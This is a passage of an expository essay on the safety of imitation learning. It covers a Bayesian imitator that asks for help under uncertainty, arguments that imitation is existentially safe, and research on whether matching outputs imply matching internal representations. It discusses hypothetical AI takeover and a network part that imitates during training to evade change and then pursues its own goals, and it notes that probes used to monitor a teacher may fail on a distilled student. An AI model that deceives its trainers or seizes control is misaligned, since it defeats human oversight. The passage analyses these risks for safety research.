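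For example, two leading hypotheses about a doctor might give the following probabilities.

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe drug A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prescribe drug B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refer to a specialist | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the doctor | – | – | 0.3 |

The imitator never refers a patient on its own, because one leading hypothesis implies that the doctor never would. If the two hypotheses disagreed completely, it would always ask. It doesn't need to have seen the situation in a test, because the hypotheses disagree as soon as the situation arises.

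The guarantees depend on the true hypothesis staying among the leading ones. If its initial weight is w, the probability that it ever drops out is at most α/w, so α should be far smaller than w. As long as it stays among them, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator is to take that action. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all steps, of its cubed probability of asking is finite.

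Their last theorem states that unlikely events stay unlikely. Let θ be the probability of asking at some step. Counting both the actions that the imitator chooses itself and those it gets by asking, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. Over many steps these factors multiply, but the limit on asking keeps the product under control. Suppose an event has probability p within t steps when the demonstrator acts alone. For very small p, the probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true hypothesis stays in the leading set, is at most roughly

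t²·A·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12) / [ln(1/p)]³

where A is the number of possible actions. The theorem also requires that the consequences of an action don't depend on who chose it.

The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w at 0.1 and α at 0.001, p has to be below roughly 10^−3,500 for the bound to be informative, even for a single step. The theorem is more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, which also have probability zero under the imitator unless the true hypothesis drops out. The theorem also needs no upper limit on harm, unlike guarantees based on the gap R between the best and worst scores. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider this important because people tend to keep the worst events the rarest.

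They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client leaves if the recommendations become strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation at three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

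All the theorems assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, as it was in this example. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this would almost certainly be false for a real person. If every leading hypothesis makes the same mistake, the hypotheses agree and the imitator acts without asking. The authors suggest that the method might still be safe if the best hypothesis on the list gives bad events a low probability, but they have not proved this. They also have no general method for estimating w, which is needed to choose α. The calculation is also impractical with a broad enough list. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues recommend this imitator but say that they lack the tools to test their proposal.

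### Situations no human has faced

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* gives a more general reason for optimism. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

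A low average loss can't by itself show that an imitator will behave well on every input, since a single catastrophic act would hardly affect the average. In several of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut, an imitator performs well on its training data and badly on a few later inputs. In one, which they attribute to Krueger, the imitator learns that people act optimally in certain contexts, and then acts optimally itself, taking over the world if necessary. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model of the whole dataset would have to be oddly cumbersome to treat people as ordinary humans in most contexts and as perfect optimisers in a few.

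Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a part of the network with its own goals could imitate people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to form beliefs about a world that continues after its current computation ends. They add that training would tend to replace it with something simpler, because its only useful work during training would be to approve the output of another part that does the imitating. They concede that this second reply is not conclusive.

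These replies concern which explanations of the data training is likely to favour, and a measured divergence can't confirm them. They also don't reduce the probability of the bad explanations to zero. Even the ideal Bayesian imitator described earlier gives such explanations some weight, which further training by reward could increase.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objects to their starting point. He argues that humans may have failed to gain total control because they lacked the ability, and that nobody has data on what a person would do with such power. He would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent, given the ability. Another participant replies that most people stop wanting more power long before that point, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good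 imitator would share both traits. Matthew answers that the gradual pace also reflects people's abilities more than their wishes. He agrees that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts that it will produce systems with that much power.

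## Do matching output distributions imply matching internal workings?

An imitator that gives every response the same probability as its target on every input might still work differently inside. This matters to anyone who plans to check a model by examining its internals, as Hubinger proposes. For a broad family of neural networks, exactly equal output probabilities do imply closely related vectors in the last layer. This result doesn't cover the earlier layers, and it can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly equal.

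### What exactly equal outputs imply

A language model turns its input x into a vector of M numbers, f(x), called a representation. It also stores a vector of M numbers, g(y), for each token y. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two vectors, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

Q(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z))

Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about two such models with the same M. If the models give every output the same probability on every input, then f(x) = A·f′(x), where f and f′ are the two models' representations and A is a fixed invertible matrix. The matrix may rotate, stretch or skew the representations, but it loses no information.

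The theorem requires diversity, which means that the representations of different inputs must differ in all M dimensions, so they can't all lie in a flat slice of the space. The same must hold for the token vectors, which is only possible with at least M + 1 tokens. A language model such as GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand numbers, can easily meet the condition, but a classifier with ten labels and a representation of a hundred numbers has too few labels to meet it.

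The proof uses the log-ratio between the probabilities of a token y and a reference token y₀:

ln[Q(y | x)/Q(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Replacing y with M different tokens gives M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x). Diversity ensures that, for some choice of tokens, these equations have exactly one solution. The second model has the same log-ratios, and they are linear functions of its own representation, f′(x), so solving the equations expresses f(x) as a linear function of f′(x).

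It follows that if a linear probe (a linear formula applied to a representation) can extract a property from one representation, another linear probe can extract it from the other. For example, if a probe can classify a statement as true or false from a teacher's representation, some probe can do the same from an exact copy's representation, although the second probe may need different weights.

The theorem doesn't cover how each network computes its representation. The two networks may have different architectures and numbers of layers. One could add numbers digit by digit while the other looks up the answers in a memorised table, and both could end with the same vectors. Nielsen and colleagues note that similar results for earlier layers remain an open problem. The theorem also doesn't apply to students with smaller representations than their teachers, or to human targets, since nothing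 suggests that people's answers come from vectors of this form.

### A small divergence with unrelated representations

Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar internal representations. For any positive limit on the divergence, they can construct two models within that limit whose representations are far from being linear functions of each other.

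Suppose M is 2 and the outputs are labels for photographs. Each label's vector is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the representations of that label's photographs cluster around the arrow. To build the second model, we shuffle the arrows among the labels and move each cluster along with its arrow. Every photograph keeps the same angle to its own label's arrow, so the most probable label stays the same. But the truck cluster, which lay between the automobiles and the ships, may now lie between the automobiles and the horses. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

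The neighbouring clusters affect only the probabilities of the less likely labels, for example whether "ship" or "horse" is more probable for a photograph of a truck. If we lengthen all the arrows, both models become more confident and these labels lose nearly all their probability. The divergence then goes to zero, but the clusters stay where they are. Nielsen and colleagues simulated this and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of representations are linear functions of each other and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

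| Length of the arrows | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

As a corollary, if each input in the training data has a single correct label (so the target has zero entropy), two models can both have a loss as close to zero as we like and still have unrelated representations.

KL misses these differences because it weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability. Suppose the target gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the imitator gives it one in ten million, with the other tokens' probabilities reduced proportionally. The forward KL is only about 10^−7 nats, but the token's logit relative to the others has risen by ln 100, or 4.6. Raising a token's probability from 50 to 99 per cent changes its logit by almost the same amount but gives a KL of 1.6 nats, about 17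 million times as large. The proof of the exact theorem weights all log-ratios equally, so an error in an unlikely token's logit can distort the reconstructed representation as much as an error in a likely one's.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffling in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. With two-number representations (M = 2), trucks lay between automobiles and ships after one training run, and between automobiles and horses after another. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18 nats, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. However, the two models diverged from each other by about 1.1 nats, which is not small. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs do so in practice. Using only two numbers also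 crowds the ten clusters around one circle, which need not happen in a larger representation.

Closeness does guarantee similar representations when it is measured by Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, this distance rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies. It makes a similar comparison across labels for each input, and takes the largest result. If the distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

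The guarantee applies usefully only to models that are very close. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart even with two dimensions. But the distance may be useful even where the proof doesn't give an informative limit. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths on a simple task of labelling points in a plane. Wider networks were closer to one another in this distance on average, and their representations were also more alike.

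### Matching logits instead of probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a simpler measure. Since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, they first shift each model's logits to average zero. The squared logit distance, d², is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. It guarantees that

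mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(M·μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions available to them. If M is 10, μ is 2 and d² is 1, the correlation is at least 0.95. A second theorem covers linear probes. If a probe can read a property from the teacher, the best probe on the student reads it with a KL error of at most a constant times d².

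A small KL divergence can also limit the logit distance, but only if no output is too unlikely. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, and τ is below one third, then

d² ≤ [4(ln τ)²/τ] · KL

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1 in 50,000, and it reaches that value only if all tokens are equally likely. Even then, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats would guarantee only that d² is at most 234,000, and guaranteeing that d² is at most 1 would take a divergence of about 0.00000004 nats. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the factor larger. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that its dependence on τ is nearly the best possible.

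They then compared the two measures as training losses for distillation. One experiment used artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of its crest. The teachers learned to make both the class and the attribute readable from a ten-number representation. Students then trained to match the teachers' output distributions by minimising either the KL divergence or the differences between logits. The table gives averages over five teachers, with five students of each kind per teacher.

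| Model | Right class | Attribute read by a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL students named the bird correctly slightly more often than their teachers did, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attribute from them. Random guessing would find the right attribute 3% of the time. Probes that an inspector relied on to monitor the teacher would not work on the student. Even for the students trained on logits, probe accuracy was 17 to 20 percentage points lower than for their teachers, despite a correlation of 0.99.

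These results don't show that two students with equally small divergences would differ this much. On the bird pictures and on a small synthetic task, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence than those trained to minimise KL, so their outputs were closer by either measure. Nielsen and colleagues did not report this for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The correlation there was about 0.77 for the logit students and 0.52 for the KL students.

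The method has not yet been tested on language models, and all the results concern the last representation. Matching logits also has a drawback when the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, because the student is then trained partly to copy that noise.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a model that predicts a process well has captured the structure behind it. They study processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a drive through a city. They prove that if a model's possible next steps are exactly the legal ones after every legal sequence, then it recovers the structure in the sense that the whole sequences it can produce are also exactly the legal ones.

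A model can predict nearly perfectly without matching its target's internal workings. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the board. But no column is full in over 99 per cent of the possible positions, so any move it picks in those positions is legal.

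For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions, such as "east, north, north", for routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a coherent map allows the same continuations after both. The table includes a test of whether the models do the same, and one in which the researchers replaced half of the model's chosen turns with other legal turns.

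| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same state | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with half the turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Detours at a tenth of the turns cut the first model's success rate to 8 per cent. The model trained on random walks did much better with detours, but its map was also incoherent. To draw a map consistent with its routes, Vafa and colleagues had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional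 random errors in following a correct map do not explain the model's incoherent map.

The probe results show why it is risky to infer a model's workings from what a probe can read. The current intersection was present in the representation over 90 per cent of the time, but the models did not consistently use it to determine which routes were possible. The map, by contrast, is a property of the model's outputs. By the theorem about perfect prediction, a model with a wrong map must also produce some wrong outputs, and the detours exposed these errors because they were unusual inputs.

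### Two ways to predict an orbit

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for Newton's law of gravity in a transformer trained to predict the positions of planets. The model was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers.

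Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas for the transformer were nonsensical and differed across five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

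Researchers found a milder version of the problem in Othello, a board game. They trained models to predict moves, then trained the same models further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still implied the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to track the information needed to predict the next move and to treat different boards with the same legal moves as similar.

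Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) explain part of the result on orbits in *From Kepler to Newton*. The earlier transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the numerical coordinates, with random noise added to the past positions, and varied how many past positions a model could use.

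In a model given only two past positions, a linear probe of the internals explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the gravitational force. In a model given 100 positions, that fell to about 90 per cent, while probes explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. Apparently the first model computed forces, as Newton did, and the second fitted an ellipse to the past orbit, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitting model was more accurate over long predictions.

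For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, Newton's and Kepler's methods give the same orbit, so a model that fits ellipses can predict such orbits perfectly without sharing the mechanism that produces them. The model would fail to generalise if a second heavy planet pulled on the first, because the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse. Output tests can find this kind of failure if they include the right inputs, but no output test can reveal a difference in mechanism that never affects the output.

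### A model of human choices

Critics have made both kinds of objection to Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) built Centaur from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it with the usual cross-entropy loss on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, computing the loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's response.

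On people outside the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. People's own unpredictability adds the same amount to each loss, so Centaur's divergence from people is 0.14 nats lower than Llama's and 0.12 nats lower than the cognitive models'. Repeat answers could help to estimate how much of the 0.44 nats comes from that unpredictability.

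Centaur kept its advantage in some experiments that differed from its training data. When a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships, Centaur's loss was 0.51 nats, against 0.61 for the specialised model. In a gambling task with three options, one more than in the most similar training tasks, Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model. Centaur also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although the training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

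Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found other failures in Centaur, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story on the site Kritik Bakis. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people commonly manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. These failures to generalise show that Centaur's outputs differ from people's on some inputs, and more training data could in principle correct them.

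Bowers's other objection would apply even if Centaur passed every such test. He compares Centaur and the human mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work differently inside. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because Centaur doesn't specify any mechanisms for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) distinguishes a system's performance on a task from the architecture and mechanisms that produce it, and argues that Centaur's makers have to justify inferring the second from the first. Pointing to similarities between neural networks and brains isn't enough, because the two differ in fundamental ways.

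Some of Centaur's failures resemble people's. In one experiment, people could predict the moves of human players in economic games but struggled to predict artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting 64 per cent of the human moves and 35 per cent of the artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up on something important for human cognition. But any sufficiently good copy of people's responses would show the same pattern, whatever its mechanism.

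Binz and colleagues also report that training the model on human choices made its internal representations better predictors of brain activity, although it was not trained for this. In one test, on recordings of five people reading short sentences, the correlation with brain activity rose by only about 0.007 on average across layers, and the rise was not statistically significant in any single layer.

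Centaur's developers describe it as a first step towards a theory of cognition, and they used it to look for a theory of how people choose between two products based on expert ratings. A second language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert even without a tie. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of its two parts. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7. The new formula therefore predicted these choices about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.
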